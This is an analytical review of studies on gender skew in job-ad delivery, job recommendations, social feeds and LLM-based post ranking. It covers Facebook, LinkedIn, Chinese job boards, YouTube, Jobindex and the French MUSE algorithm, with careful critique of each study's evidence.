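| Nvidia and Netflix (software engineers) | 19% of all staff and 35% of technical staff | 3 | 3 | 0 |
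| Leith Automotive and Reeds Jewelers (sales) | 18% and 62% across their industries | 3 | 2 | 1 |

In all nine "conversion" trials, Facebook showed the advert for the employer or industry with more women to a larger proportion of women. Differences in qualifications can't easily explain this, nor can rival bids or the time of day, which affected both adverts in a pair equally. The skew was smaller, but still present, when the advertiser's goal was "reach". The choice of goal therefore seems to account for part of the skew, and the platform's own methods for the rest.

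LinkedIn's one significant result barely passed the significance threshold, and the paper is inconsistent about the result's direction. With nine trials, there is about a 37% chance of at least one significant result even if no skew exists.

These trials could still have missed a modest skew on LinkedIn. In one, women made up 49% of the Domino's audience and 54% of the Instacart audience, among viewers whose gender the researchers could infer. With about 450 such impressions per advert, the difference needed to be about 6.5 percentage points to be statistically significant. LinkedIn also hid the county of more than 40% of these adverts' viewers. The results are good evidence that LinkedIn's skew was smaller than Facebook's, but weaker evidence that LinkedIn had none. They also cover only adverts, not InstaJob or LinkedIn's other recommendations.

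### Global Witness's tests in Europe and beyond

The best-known tests outside the United States compare different occupations. Global Witness, a campaign group, posted real job adverts on Facebook in the United Kingdom in 2021. Men made up 96% of the people who saw the advert for mechanics and 75% of those who saw the one for pilots. Women made up 95% of the people who saw the advert for nursery nurses and 77% of those who saw the one for psychologists.

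The group later ran similar adverts elsewhere. Ekklesia reported that across France, Ireland, the Netherlands, India, South Africa and the UK, 90.9% of those who saw the mechanic's advert were men and 78.6% of those who saw the preschool teacher's were women.

The mechanic figure is close to what the gender-blind algorithm in the earlier example would produce, so it is weak evidence about the cause. The Dutch advert for a receptionist is more informative, because 97% of its viewers were women and far more men could do that job than have trained as preschool teachers. But without a similar job for comparison, the test can't separate the effect of Facebook's predictions from the effect of differences in who wants the work.

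The pattern also varied between countries. According to a CNN report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, women made up only 39% of those who saw the psychologist advert in India, and 45% of those who saw the pilot advert in South Africa. A single fixed stereotype about each occupation would not produce that variation. Facebook's predictions may have reflected local behaviour, or the price of reaching women may have differed between countries.

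Facebook responded to the British test by saying that its system shows people the jobs that would interest them most, according to IZA World of Labor's *Facebook gets accused of failing to prevent sexist job advertising*. Equality bodies in the Netherlands and France nevertheless ruled against Meta, Facebook's owner, in 2025.

Berty Bannor, a lawyer for one of the groups that complained, said in Anadolu Agency's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* (2026) that the adverts came from the job site Indeed and used gender-neutral images and wording. Bannor also said that Meta acknowledged at a hearing that the algorithm uses gender, along with age, interests and location. If so, gender could affect delivery directly as well as through proxies. But this is an opponent's account of what Meta said, and it doesn't include how much weight the algorithm gave gender.

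### Meta's variance reduction system

Meta has built software, called the variance reduction system, to reduce such skews in the United States. It agreed to do so for housing adverts in a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice. TipRanks, an investment site, quoted Meta's announcement in January 2023 that the system was running for housing adverts in the United States and would extend to job and credit adverts there over the following year. The extension to jobs was voluntary.

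The system compares two proportions. One is women's share of all the advert impressions that the eligible audience received on Meta in the past 30 days, and the other is their share of this advert's impressions. The "variance" for gender is

$$\tfrac12\sum_{g\in\{\text{women},\,\text{men}\}}\left|\text{eligible share}_g-\text{delivered share}_g\right|.$$

If women and men each account for half of the eligible impressions but women get 60% of an advert's impressions, the variance is 0.10. The system then adjusts the bids to bring the proportions closer together. The settlement requires a gender variance of no more than 0.10 for 91.7% of housing adverts with at least 1,000 impressions.

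The system tries to reduce a skew whether it comes from rival bids, predicted clicks or differences in qualifications, so the gap it tries to remove is close to the broadest definition of the algorithm's share. It counts views rather than viewers. In an example from Imana and colleagues, an advert would therefore count as perfectly balanced if 100 men saw it once each and one woman saw it 100 times.

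Their 2025 study was the first independent test of the system. They ran 36 pairs of adverts and declared one advert in each pair as housing, which switched the system on. The system clearly reduced racial skew. In 15 of the 18 gender comparisons, the variance was already below 0.05 without the system, so there was little to correct. With the system on, adverts reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the price of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12%.

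The system may have less effect on job adverts than on housing adverts. When the researchers ran a hair-product advert without the system, Black users made up 60–65% of its audience. That share fell to 43–44% when they declared the advert as housing, but only to 55–60% when they declared it as employment. This gives some reason to doubt that the system works equally well for jobs, but the researchers tested only one advert, and for race rather than gender, so the result doesn't show how well the system balances women and men.

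Imana and colleagues got better results by dividing the budget equally between separate campaigns for each group, which reached more people than Meta's system did for the same money. But an employer may not be able to do this. Lambrecht and Tucker tried to run separate campaigns for women and men, which would have let them pay extra to reach women. Facebook rejected the campaigns under its rules against discrimination in job adverts, which also prevent employers from excluding women.

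Google allowed this approach for an advert that wasn't about jobs. For *Into the Unknown* (2026), Corpus and Koenecke worked with an American state agency whose Google Search adverts offered help to small businesses. The adverts had persistently reached more users whom Google labelled male than female. Splitting the budget reduced the skew, and including users whose gender Google couldn't infer kept the extra cost down.

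These recent audits leave it unclear how evenly Facebook delivers job adverts to women and men today. The paired-job trials took place in early 2021, before Meta's system existed. The US Department of Justice said that court oversight of the system would run through June 27, 2026. Unless that oversight was extended, Meta now decides how strictly to apply the system to housing adverts, as it always has for job adverts.

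### What an outsider cannot see

The paired-job trials are strong evidence that something in Facebook's predictions, unrelated to qualifications, affected who saw the adverts. They can't show whether those predictions were accurate, because two different explanations would produce the same skew. Women may have been more likely to respond to Instacart's advert than to Domino's, even though the jobs had the same requirements, because of the hours or because more of them knew the company, and Facebook's software may have learned this from past clicks. Or the software may have relied on a crude association between women and groceries that was wrong for many of the people it excluded.

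Click rates from the experiments don't settle this, because they cover only people the algorithm selected. An outcome test at the margin would help, but it requires Facebook's scores. Showing the same adverts to randomly chosen women and men and comparing their clicks with the predictions would also help. Ali and colleagues already suggest random delivery as a possible remedy for some adverts.

The experiments also don't show that anyone missed out on a job. In Lambrecht and Tucker's campaign, men got 28% more impressions but only 2% more clicks (3,570 compared with 3,507), because women clicked at a higher rate. More women would presumably have clicked if more had seen the advert, but it led to careers information, not a vacancy. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann linked to real vacancies but counted impressions, not applications. Some women who didn't see an advert may have found the job through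 a search, and others may never have learned of it.

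## Experiments that change only the stated gender or the information supplied

The advert experiments compared audiences of real women and men, whose training, interests and past clicks differ. Researchers can remove those differences with a matched-profile audit, in which they create pairs of fictitious users who are alike except for gender and record what the platform recommends to each.

If the men's accounts get systematically different recommendations from the women's, the cause must be the gender signal or people's responses to it. A difference that appears as soon as the accounts go live comes from how the algorithm handles gender, because nobody has reacted to them yet. A month later, recruiters may have opened the women's profiles more often than the men's, and the algorithm may have learned from their clicks, so a difference could come from either cause.

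A single pair proves little, because even identical accounts can get different lists if a vacancy closes between page loads or the platform deliberately spreads applicants across vacancies. Chance differences like these have no consistent direction, so they tend to average out over many pairs.

An audit that uses new accounts estimates only the direct effect of gender, because the invented woman and man have the same education and career.

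### Four Chinese job boards

In *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems*, Zhang and Kuhn (2025) used this design on China's four largest job boards, all of which require job seekers to state their gender. They created 2,240 profiles covering four cities and 35 types of job on each board. The profiles in each pair had the same qualifications, current job and desired job, and differed only in the stated gender and a name chosen to match it.

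The researchers activated both profiles in a pair at the same time and immediately collected the jobs the board recommended. They logged in again after two, four and six weeks, and each time they used each profile to apply to its own top ten recommendations.

Between July 2020 and April 2021, the profiles received 177,320 recommendations. Within pairs, 87.6% of recommendations were the same for the man and the woman. The table compares men's recommended jobs with women's, first among the jobs that only one of the pair saw and then among all recommendations.

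| Men's jobs compared with women's | Jobs shown to only one of the pair | All recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised pay | 1.5% higher | 0.2% higher |
| Experience requested | 7.2% higher | 0.9% higher |
| Stereotypically female content | 0.58 standard deviations lower | 0.07 lower |
| Stereotypically male content | 0.13 standard deviations higher | 0.02 higher |

The gap looks much larger or smaller depending on which column is reported. The abstract of Zhang and Kuhn's 2024 version reported 0.58 for female content, while the 2025 abstract reports the same gap as 0.07. The 0.58 figure excludes the seven in eight jobs that both profiles saw, so 0.07 is the better guide to what a job seeker would notice.

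To measure stereotypical content, the researchers took the 172 most common words and phrases in the job adverts. They scored each from 0 to 4 according to how many of four outside sources classed it as female (or male), then added up the scores in each advert. The sources were a set of published word lists, two surveys and ChatGPT. Adverts shown only to women more often mentioned patience, carefulness, administrative tasks, flexible schedules, maternity leave and the applicant's face or figure. Adverts shown only to men more often mentioned leadership, overtime, night work and working under pressure.

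Most of these differences were present as soon as the profiles went live, and the initial gaps were about as large as those over the whole experiment, although the initial pay gap was not statistically significant by itself. The profiles had no history at that point and differed only in gender, so the boards' algorithms must have used gender, which Chinese law allows.

The recommendations diverged as the profiles built up a history. The share of jobs that only one profile in a pair saw rose from 9.7% at the start to 12.2% after two weeks and 17.6% by the last round. Some of that increase could have happened without any difference in gender. Two identical male profiles that started with slightly different lists would apply to different jobs, and their later lists might diverge too. The experiment had no identical pairs of the same gender, so it couldn't measure how large this effect was.

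The gap in stereotypically female content is better evidence, because drift alone wouldn't move it consistently in one direction. It grew from about 0.04 to 0.10 standard deviations, while the gaps in pay, education, experience, firm size and male content showed no significant trend. Zhang and Kuhn think recruiters contributed, because the gap was larger for pairs whose profiles recruiters had viewed more often. Views of the women's profiles accounted for this pattern. They call the evidence suggestive, since pairs in busy job markets may get both more views and more varied recommendations.

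The profiles also applied to whatever was ranked first, which most people don't do. If a woman ignored the stereotypical suggestions, the algorithm might learn to stop making them, and if she liked them, it might make even more.

These gaps are small partly because of the design. Every profile asked for a specific occupation in a specific industry, so the audit could hardly detect an algorithm that steered women from engineering into administration. It also did not measure the gap between real women and men with different careers. But its results complicate the use of application records as evidence of what women want. As Zhang and Kuhn point out, women and men may seem to choose stereotypical jobs when they have simply seen different ones.

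The boards were in effect using gender to guess who wanted flexible hours or no travel, preferences that none of the profiles had specified. The guess saves time for a woman with typical preferences but wastes the time of a woman without them. Zhang and Kuhn suggest that the boards ask job seekers about these preferences directly.

### YouTube bots with scripted interests

In *Gender Bias in YouTube Exposure*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 160 automated accounts, 80 "male-coded" and 80 "female-coded". The labels were based on what the bots watched and on audience data for each video category. Male-coded bots mostly watched videos about cars, sports and gaming, while female-coded bots mostly watched how-to and style videos and personal blogs. Each bot first watched ten chosen videos, then followed YouTube's recommendations for 150 steps. Throughout, 80% of its viewing came from its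 coded interests and 20% from news and politics.

Over the last 50 steps, political videos made up 17.2% of recommendations to female-coded bots and 13.4% of those to male-coded bots. Law and crime accounted for 9.4% of the political videos recommended to female-coded bots and 17.8% of those recommended to male-coded bots. Female-coded bots received more political videos about international affairs and culture.

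This is a controlled experiment on viewing interests, not on gender. YouTube may have inferred that the bots were men or women, or it may only have learned that people who watch car and gaming videos also watch crime news. In the second case, a woman who loves gaming would get the "male" recommendations. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because no bot combined one gender's account details with the other's interests. The male-coded bots' recommendations also covered a wider range of video categories, but this may be because those bots were scripted to have three favourite categories and the others only two.

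Tan and colleagues also simulated an algorithm that rated users as more similar if they had the same gender label. The gender groups drifted towards different political topics, even though their political interests did not differ at the start. This shows that such an adjustment would be enough to produce a split, but not that YouTube makes one, and Tan and colleagues do not claim that it does.

The experiment is more useful for measuring how viewing acts as a proxy for gender. If women and men watch different things, an algorithm that responds only to viewing will recommend different political content to them. But the real gap would be much smaller than the gap between the bots, because real audiences overlap. Suppose 60% of men and 40% of women watched like the male-coded bots and everyone else watched like the female-coded ones. The difference of about 8 percentage points in law and crime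 would shrink to less than 2.

To isolate gender, researchers would have to vary the account's gender and its interests independently. *You See It, They Don't*, a 2026 study of Instagram comments, came closer to this. It describes accounts with gender set in the account settings, the same date of birth, meaningless usernames and empty biographies. But the study had only four accounts, one for each combination of gender and American political party, so any gender difference depends on comparing two accounts with two others.

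Using more accounts is possible but difficult. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes a plan for 80 copies of each of 14 personas, with names matching each account's assigned gender. Verification failures during account setup reduced the total from 1,120 to 826.

### The LinkedIn gender switch

In November 2025, women on LinkedIn ran an uncontrolled version of the matched-profile test on themselves, many of them under the hashtag #WearthePants. Rosseinsky, in *Do women really need to pretend they are men on LinkedIn*, traces the trend to the entrepreneurs Cindy Gallop and Jane Evans, who asked two men to post the same text at the same time as them. The women together had more than 154,000 followers and the men about 9,400, but the men's posts reached more people.

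Others then changed their own profiles. The table gives some of the results they reported to journalists or on LinkedIn, taken from Rosseinsky's article, Telford's *Why women on LinkedIn are masquerading as men*, Hinchliffe's *Does white men's content get seen by more people on LinkedIn?* (2025), and The Persistent's *We've Been Here Before*.

| User | What changed | Reported result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
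| Megan Cornish | Gender, wording of profile and posts | Views up 399% in a week | Rosseinsky |
| Lucy Ferguson | Name, for 24 hours | Impressions up 818% on the previous seven days | Hinchliffe |
| Rosie Taylor | Gender setting only | People reached up 220% | Hinchliffe |
| Jessica Doyle Mekkes | Gender setting, not name | Impressions up 700% | The Persistent |
| Felice Ayling | Gender setting only | Impressions more than doubled over about three months | Rosseinsky |
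| Cass Cooper, who is Black | Profile made to look like a white man's, then a Black man's | Reach fell, and fell further as a Black man | Telford |

LinkedIn replied that its systems don't use gender, age or race to decide how visible a post is. Sakshi Jain, its head of responsible AI, said staff had tested a number of the posts and found that gender and pronouns had not influenced their distribution, according to Social Media Today. Jain listed position, industry, network and activity among the signals the feed uses.

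The users' results are weak evidence against that reply, because much more than the stated gender changed. Cornish had ChatGPT rewrite her profile and some old posts in a more "male-coded" style. Sifted reports that others added words such as "drive" and "accelerate". If reach rose, the new wording could have caused it, either because the algorithm favoured it or because readers did.

A more basic problem is timing. Many of the women tried the switch because their reach had recently dropped, and an unusually bad period tends to be followed by a more normal one whatever anybody does. Reusing posts that had done badly creates the same problem. Cornish chose such posts to rewrite, and Rachel Maron, another participant, reposted material that had previously got fewer than 150 impressions and this time got 30,717. Comparing one day with the week before also depends heavily on whether a single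 post happens to spread widely.

The trend itself may have attracted readers. When a woman suddenly appears as "Luke" or with a drawn-on moustache, her followers may click out of curiosity. People with dramatic results also have more reason to post about them. If 1,000 people tried the switch and one in twenty would have had an exceptionally good week anyway, there would be 50 striking stories even if the switch had no effect. Telford's review of hundreds of posts and comments did find women and men who reported no meaningful change, but nobody knows how many others didn't report their results.

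Readers can also react to an author's gender. If they click more on a post because a man seems to have written it, the algorithm will spread it further without using gender. As Social Media Today observes, this can't explain a rise in reach after a user changes only the gender setting, if readers don't see that setting. Taylor's, Mekkes's and Ayling's results are therefore the most relevant to LinkedIn's claim, but they only compare single accounts before and after a change.

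Gallop and Evans's original test avoided two of these problems by posting the same text at the same time, but it didn't hold the audience constant. A large following built up over 20 years may include many people who rarely log in, so a small account can easily reach a bigger share of its followers.

### What a proper trial would need

Researchers could recruit existing users for a controlled trial and randomly assign the weeks in which each user's gender setting is "male" or "female". Everyone would publish prewritten posts at fixed times, without mentioning the trial. Separate groups would change either the name and photograph or the wording, so that the researchers could separate the effect of the setting from the effects of readers' reactions and writing style. The researchers would announce the main measure beforehand and publish the results for every account, including those that saw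 no change.

A small trial can test the most dramatic claims. Suppose an account's weekly reach often varies by a factor of two or so (a standard deviation of 0.8 on a logarithmic scale). A trial would then need about 300 accounts in each of two separate groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% difference. If switching the stated gender quadrupled reach, fewer than ten accounts in each group would be enough.

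No trial like this seems to have appeared in 2026. Inman's *Manning Up On LinkedIn* (2026) describes another test of one account, with results after a week. *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, by Behzad, Devic and colleagues, audits the ranking that recruiters see when they search for candidates, which is a different system from the feed. The researchers had to infer candidates' gender from the results, so they couldn't change it and see what happened.

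*Whose Posts Get Ranked* (2026), a study of the social network Bluesky, compares the positions of posts with identical text on the same feed, using 64,853 sets of copies. In the pairs it examines most closely, the copies appeared within two hours of each other. Comparing women's and men's copies in this way would control for wording and, roughly, for timing, but not for differences in the posters' followers or past popularity, which a randomised switch would also control for.

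### Ranking posts by their text

A feed that isn't given an author's gender can still respond to what the author writes. This matters more as platforms use language models to process posts. LinkedIn had added language models to its feed by August 2025. Hutchinson (2026), in *LinkedIn explains its improved content recommendation system*, describes a newer model that uses them to choose posts from people a member doesn't follow. This model relies on embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text.

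Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, tested what happens when a language model ranks posts. They used 10,000 posts from Twitter (now X) by 1,000 people who had stated their gender, age, race, politics and five other characteristics in a survey. Researchers in this area often guess authors' gender from the same text that the algorithm ranks, a weakness that the survey data avoids.

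The researchers sorted the posts by date into 100 pools of 100. They then asked three models, GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to pick the best ten from each pool. They varied the instruction, asking for posts that were popular, engaging, informative or controversial, for example, and they varied the information supplied with each post:

1. the text alone;
2. the text with data on the author's account, such as the number of followers;
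3. the text with data on the post, such as likes and retweets;
4. the text with both kinds of platform data;
5. all of the above with the author's nine stated characteristics.

Skew was a group's share of the recommended posts minus its share of the posts the model did not recommend. When the models were given only the posts' text, the gender skew depended heavily on the instruction. Averaged over the three models, it was within a percentage point of zero for "popular" and "engaging" posts. For "controversial" posts it was 11.5 points in favour of men, the largest skew for any characteristic. With that skew, if men wrote 46% of the posts, matching their share of the authors, they would have written about 56% of the recommended posts and 45% of the rest.

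That instruction was broader than the label "controversial" suggests. It called for posts that were "thought-provoking or would generate debate and discussion", which many platforms might reasonably want.

The models also differed, so an average near zero doesn't mean that each one was neutral. Claude and Gemini favoured men's posts under every instruction, by up to 14.2 points. GPT-4o Mini favoured women's posts by 6.6 points under "popular" and 7.0 under "engaging", but men's by 7.3 under "controversial".

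Much of the skew seems to come from the kinds of posts the models select. With a plain instruction to rank the posts, the share about news and social concerns was 27.6 percentage points higher among recommended posts than among the rest. The models also tended to pick longer, more negative and more opinionated posts. If men in the sample wrote more posts of this kind, the models would favor men's posts even without any information about who wrote them.

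Pagan and colleagues estimated how strongly an author's gender predicted whether a post was selected, before and after adjusting for topic, length, sentiment and other measured features of the text. For Claude, the adjustment reduced the coefficient for male authors from 0.10 to 0.04, which means the odds advantage for men's posts fell from about 11% to about 4%. A gender difference remained for all three models.

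The remainder could come from aspects of style that the researchers didn't measure, or from the models inferring the author's gender from the text. When asked, Claude guessed authors' gender correctly 69% of the time, compared with 54% for always answering "woman". The other two models mostly refused to guess. Neither the ability to guess gender nor the adjustment can establish whether a model uses such guesses in ranking.

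Adding the platform data generally widened the existing skews across the nine characteristics, though older authors, for example, lost some of their advantage. The models relied considerably on likes when they had that data, and likes partly reflect how much attention an author already had. The average number of followers among recommended authors rose from about 57,000 with text alone to about 116,000 when the models also had data on each post's performance. A few very large accounts dominate those averages, since the median author had 133 followers.

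The source of the skew depended on the instruction. For "controversial" posts, the text accounted for 72% of the total skew and the platform data for 15%. For "engaging" posts, the text accounted for 29% and the platform data for 58%. These figures combine all nine characteristics, so they don't show how much each source contributed to the gender skew.

Telling the models the authors' characteristics had little effect, but the models received this information only after they had the text and the platform data. Stated gender might have mattered more if it had come first. The researchers also revealed all nine characteristics at once, so their experiment, unlike the Chinese audit, doesn't isolate the effect of stating gender.

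The experiment covers only ranking. Real feeds also consider each viewer's interests and learn from responses, which could increase or reduce the skew. The people who wrote the posts were older than Twitter users in general, and newer models may favour different posts. The researchers also had no measure of which posts would have generated debate. If men's posts would have generated more, the 11.5-point skew could contain no error against the objective, and the algorithm's share would be zero under the definition that counts only such errors. Under the broadest definition, the whole skew would count as algorithmic bias.

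### Not using gender and not producing a gap

LinkedIn's statement that its feed doesn't use gender is compatible with women's posts getting less reach than men's. Let $x$ stand for everything the algorithm does use, such as topic, industry and past engagement. If gender plays no further part, the chance that the feed promotes a post is

$$P(\text{promoted}\mid \text{gender})=\sum_x P(\text{promoted}\mid x)\,P(x\mid \text{gender}).$$

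The rule $P(\text{promoted}\mid x)$ is the same for everyone, but it will promote women's and men's posts at different rates unless both groups have the same mix of $x$ or the differences happen to cancel out.

Suppose a feed promotes 30% of posts about business news and 10% of all others. If half of men's posts and 30% of women's are about business news, the feed will promote 20% of men's posts and 16% of women's. A woman who changes her gender setting to male will see no effect, because the feed doesn't use that setting. If she writes more about business news, the feed will promote a larger share of her posts. A perfect matched-profile trial on this feed would find no direct effect of gender, even though the feed promotes men's posts at a rate 4 percentage points higher.

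Frithiofsson, a LinkedIn user quoted in an AFP story carried by Mathrubhumi, made much the same distinction during the 2025 dispute. She doubted that LinkedIn's code contained any instruction to promote women less, but thought bias could still emerge from the data and from norms about how a professional sounds.

The Chinese job boards used gender directly, but the resulting differences in pay and experience were tiny. Using gender can even narrow a gap, as it did when LinkedIn corrected the scores for "People Also Viewed".

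The two claims therefore need different evidence. Switching the gender setting at random would test whether LinkedIn's feed responds to it. To find out whether the feed produces a gap, someone would have to compare the reach of women's and men's posts across the platform, both overall and among posts with similar topics and audiences. LinkedIn told Rosseinsky that it regularly checks millions of posts for gender-related disparities, but its statement included no figures.

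Outsiders could do this without seeing anyone's private data. *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (2025) describes an audit in which LinkedIn let researchers query 70 million feed-ranking events. The queries ran on LinkedIn's side, and the system added statistical noise to the answers to avoid revealing individual records. The audit looked at features such as industry and education, and LinkedIn could allow the same kind of query for gender.

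## Comparing recommendations with what people choose unaided

Researchers can test whether an algorithm's recommendations are more skewed than the choices people make without it by comparing the two. Switching the gender on a profile can show whether the algorithm responds to gender, but it doesn't make this comparison. If women are 40% of the candidates recruiters find by themselves but 30% of those an algorithm recommends for the same jobs, the algorithm seems to have added to the gap. This is the baseline definition of the algorithm's share, which uses unaided choice as the baseline.

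The method is appealing because it doesn't require anyone to define a fair list. But it requires that the recommendations and choices concern the same jobs or users and that people made the choices unaided, and few studies meet both conditions.

### Bias disparity

Tsintzou, Pitoura and Tsaparas (2018), in *Bias Disparity in Recommendation Systems*, proposed a measure for this comparison. It starts from the preference ratio, which is the share of a group's selections that fall in one category, such as the share of women's film choices that are action films. Bias disparity is the relative change from the preference ratio in users' own selections ($PR_S$) to the one in their recommendations ($PR_R$). For group $G$ and category $C$,

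$$\text{bias disparity}=\frac{PR_R}{PR_S}-1.$$

A positive value means that the recommendations contain more of the category than the group chose for itself.

Tsintzou and colleagues calculated bias disparity for 278 women and 981 men who had rated many action and romance films on the website MovieLens. They used a simple algorithm that recommends what similar users have chosen. Action films made up about 48.8% of the women's selections and 57.3% of their recommendations, so the bias disparity was 0.573 / 0.488 − 1, or about 0.17. The larger number of men explains only part of this, because the figure was still 0.11 with equal numbers of women and men.

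Bias disparity doesn't measure the gap between women and men. In the same test, action films rose from 71% of the men's selections to 86% of their recommendations, so the gender gap grew from 22 percentage points to 29. If the men's share had stayed at 71%, the women's bias disparity would still have been 0.17, but the gap would have shrunk to 14 points.

The result also depends on the algorithm. *Crank up the volume* (Lin, Mobasher and colleagues, 2019) tested eight algorithms on nearly the same data, and some amplified the preference for action films while others dampened it. Two of them, BiasedMF and SVD++, brought the share of action films in the recommendations close to half for both genders, which the researchers considered fairer to women.

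But those two were also the least accurate. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, they scored 0.20 and 0.17, while a list of the most popular films scored 0.48. Since 52% of the films in the data were action films, random recommendations would have been about half action. An algorithm can apparently narrow a gap just by learning users' preferences poorly.

### Jobindex's recruiters and their algorithm

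The most direct comparison for hiring comes from Jobindex, the Danish job portal. Its recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, each search has started with an algorithm's list of 100 candidates, which recruiters can work through or skip. The search results hide candidates' names, photographs and gender.

Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 jobs that recruiters completed between April 2023 and July 2025. Recruiters checked the recommendations for 37,070 of these jobs and skipped them for 21,695. The researchers took candidates' gender from their profiles or inferred it from their first names, which left it unknown for about 23% of CVs.

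They measured balance with the conditional demographic parity (CDP) ratio, which is the ratio of selection rates within a chosen set of candidates:

$$\text{CDP ratio}=\frac{P(\text{selected}\mid \text{woman},Q)}{P(\text{selected}\mid \text{man},Q)},$$

where $Q$ is the set of candidates who count as qualified. The table gives the average of the monthly ratios.

| Who selected the candidates | Jobs | Ratio |
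|---|---|---|
| Recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 21,695 | 0.813 |
| The algorithm (its top candidates) | 58,765 | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who checked the recommendations and then searched | 37,070 | 0.854 |
| Of these: candidates chosen from the list | 37,070 | 0.791 |
| Of these: candidates found in later searches | 37,070 | 0.876 |

The recruiters' ratio covers everyone they contacted, about 23 people per job, while the algorithm's covers the same number of people from the top of each list, as if Jobindex had contacted them automatically.

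Kaya and Bogers conclude that the algorithm alone underrepresents women more than recruiters do, and that the combination of recruiter and algorithm is "more than the sum of its parts". They suspect that the algorithm picked up biases from the years when recruiters could still see names and photographs.

The evidence that combining recruiters' judgment with the algorithm's recommendations helps is weak, because recruiters chose when to check the list. Kaya and Bogers say this often depended on the job's industry and how hard the job seemed. The algorithm's top candidates had a ratio of 0.710 in the jobs where recruiters checked the list. The average over all jobs was 0.699, so the ratio must have been about 0.68 in the jobs where they didn't. The algorithm was the same throughout, so the difference must come from the jobs or from which CVs were available at the time.

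This is enough to explain the combination's advantage. The recruiters' ratio was 0.813 in the skipped jobs and 0.854 in the checked jobs, about 1.20 times the algorithm's in each case. The adjustment is rough, since averages of monthly ratios don't combine exactly, but it leaves little reason to think that checking the list led recruiters to contact more women.

Kaya and Bogers also misreport the difference between recruiters who checked the list and those who skipped it. They give it as 0.063, but 0.854 minus 0.813 is 0.041. The figure of 0.063 is 0.876 minus 0.813, the difference between only the candidates found in later searches and those of recruiters who skipped the list. They correctly report 0.063 for that comparison too. The two results have different significance levels, so the error may affect only the size of the difference and not the test.

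The high ratio in the later searches could have arisen without the recommendations inspiring anyone. The algorithm's lists contained relatively few women, so a recruiter who had already contacted several suitable men from the list would find proportionally more women among the suitable people who remained. Laboratory studies of recruiters can avoid such problems by assigning recommendations at random, and Jobindex could do the same with real vacancies.

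Kaya and Bogers also report that the ratios rose over the 27 months in the jobs where recruiters checked the list. The ratio for the algorithm's own lists in those jobs rose too, although nobody retrained the algorithm. A change in the vacancies or in the CV database is therefore a likelier explanation than the one Kaya and Bogers suggest, which is that recruiters gradually learned the algorithm's strengths and weaknesses.

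There is stronger evidence that the algorithm's lists were less balanced than the recruiters' selections. In the jobs where recruiters checked the list, its top candidates had a ratio of 0.710, while the people recruiters contacted had a ratio of 0.854. Both figures cover the same jobs and the same database, so differences between jobs can't explain the gap.

It is less clear how much the algorithm added, because a list of recommendations is more like a page of search results than a final selection. Recruiters who skipped the list viewed CVs with a ratio of 0.687, then contacted people with a ratio of 0.813. In those jobs, the algorithm's full list of 100 had a ratio of about 0.61, by the same rough calculation as before. The difference between the full list and the CVs recruiters viewed in their own searches is therefore about 0.07, while the difference between the algorithm's top candidates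 and the people contacted is about 0.13.

Kaya and Bogers attribute the rise between viewing and contacting to closer scrutiny, and suggest that recruiters may want diverse shortlists. Recruiters would find it difficult to balance a shortlist deliberately without names, photographs or gender, though CVs can contain other clues. Alternatively, the women who appeared in the results may have been better matches, on average, than the men.

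None of these ratios shows whether recruiters or the algorithm treated equally suitable women and men alike, because, despite the word "conditional", $Q$ in the main analysis was every CV available online that month. Suppose a database holds 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and a mechanic's job suits 20 of the women and 180 of the men. A recruiter who contacts 10% of each suitable group contacts 2 women and 18 men. The ratio is 1 among suitable candidates but 0.11 among all CVs.

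Kaya and Bogers partly address this by comparing women and men whose CVs fall in the same job category. Recruiters contacted men at a higher rate in about 85% of the 87 categories, including some where most of the CVs belong to women. In childcare, where women had 64% of the CVs, the ratio of women's contact rate to men's was 0.73. It was 0.59 for electricians and 1.39 for executive management.

These comparisons come closer to comparing like with like, but the categories are broad and a CV can be in several, so a woman in the electrician category might be looking for office work. The category figures also cover only the people recruiters contacted, so they can't show whether the algorithm did better or worse within each category.

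### Recommendations and hires in France

In the French audit, Bied and colleagues studied MUSE, a job recommendation algorithm trained on about 242,000 hires in the Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes region, with no information about gender. They took people who found work without MUSE, in weeks outside its training data, and compared the job each person got with the job MUSE ranked first for them.

They used machine learning to estimate the gaps that remained between women and men with similar qualifications and search criteria.

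| Women compared with similar men | Jobs they got | Jobs MUSE ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 1.0% lower | 0.5% lower |
| Weekly hours | 1.1 fewer | 0.7 fewer |
| Share in male-dominated occupations | 14.1 points lower | 5.8 points lower |
| Share with permanent contracts | 3.4 points lower | 2.7 points lower |
| Distance from home | 1.7 km shorter | 0.5 km longer |
| Fit with search criteria (0 to 1) | 0.019 lower | 0.022 lower |

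The gaps in hours and occupation were significantly smaller in the recommendations than in the hires. The gaps in pay, contracts and fit did not differ significantly between the two. From these results, the researchers concluded that MUSE did not widen existing gaps.

A smaller gap between men and women isn't always an improvement. For example, women took jobs closer to home than similar men did, while MUSE recommended them jobs slightly further away. If the women wanted a short commute, the algorithm removed a difference they would have preferred to keep.

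A gap in hires can come from job seekers' choices or from recruiters' prejudice, so Bied and colleagues also looked at which jobs people applied for. If MUSE had learned recruiters' prejudice, its recommendations might show larger gaps than the applications, but they didn't. In this smaller sample, women applied for jobs that paid 1.2% less than those similar men applied for, and MUSE recommended jobs to women that paid 1.1% less than those it recommended to similar men.

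However, applications aren't a pure record of preferences either. In Bied and colleagues' model, leaving aside a random element, a job seeker applies if

$$U-U_0>\frac{k}{\tilde\pi},$$

where $U$ is the value of the job to that person, $U_0$ is the value of going without it, $k$ is the cost of applying, and $\tilde\pi$ is the person's own estimate of the chance of success. Suppose applying costs 1 unit. Someone who expects a 20% chance will apply if the job is worth more than 5 units above the alternative, but someone who expects a 10% chance will hold out for more than 10. If women expect rejection more often than men, rightly or wrongly, they will skip some jobs that they want just as much. An algorithm that matches their applications will repeat that pattern and appear to add nothing.

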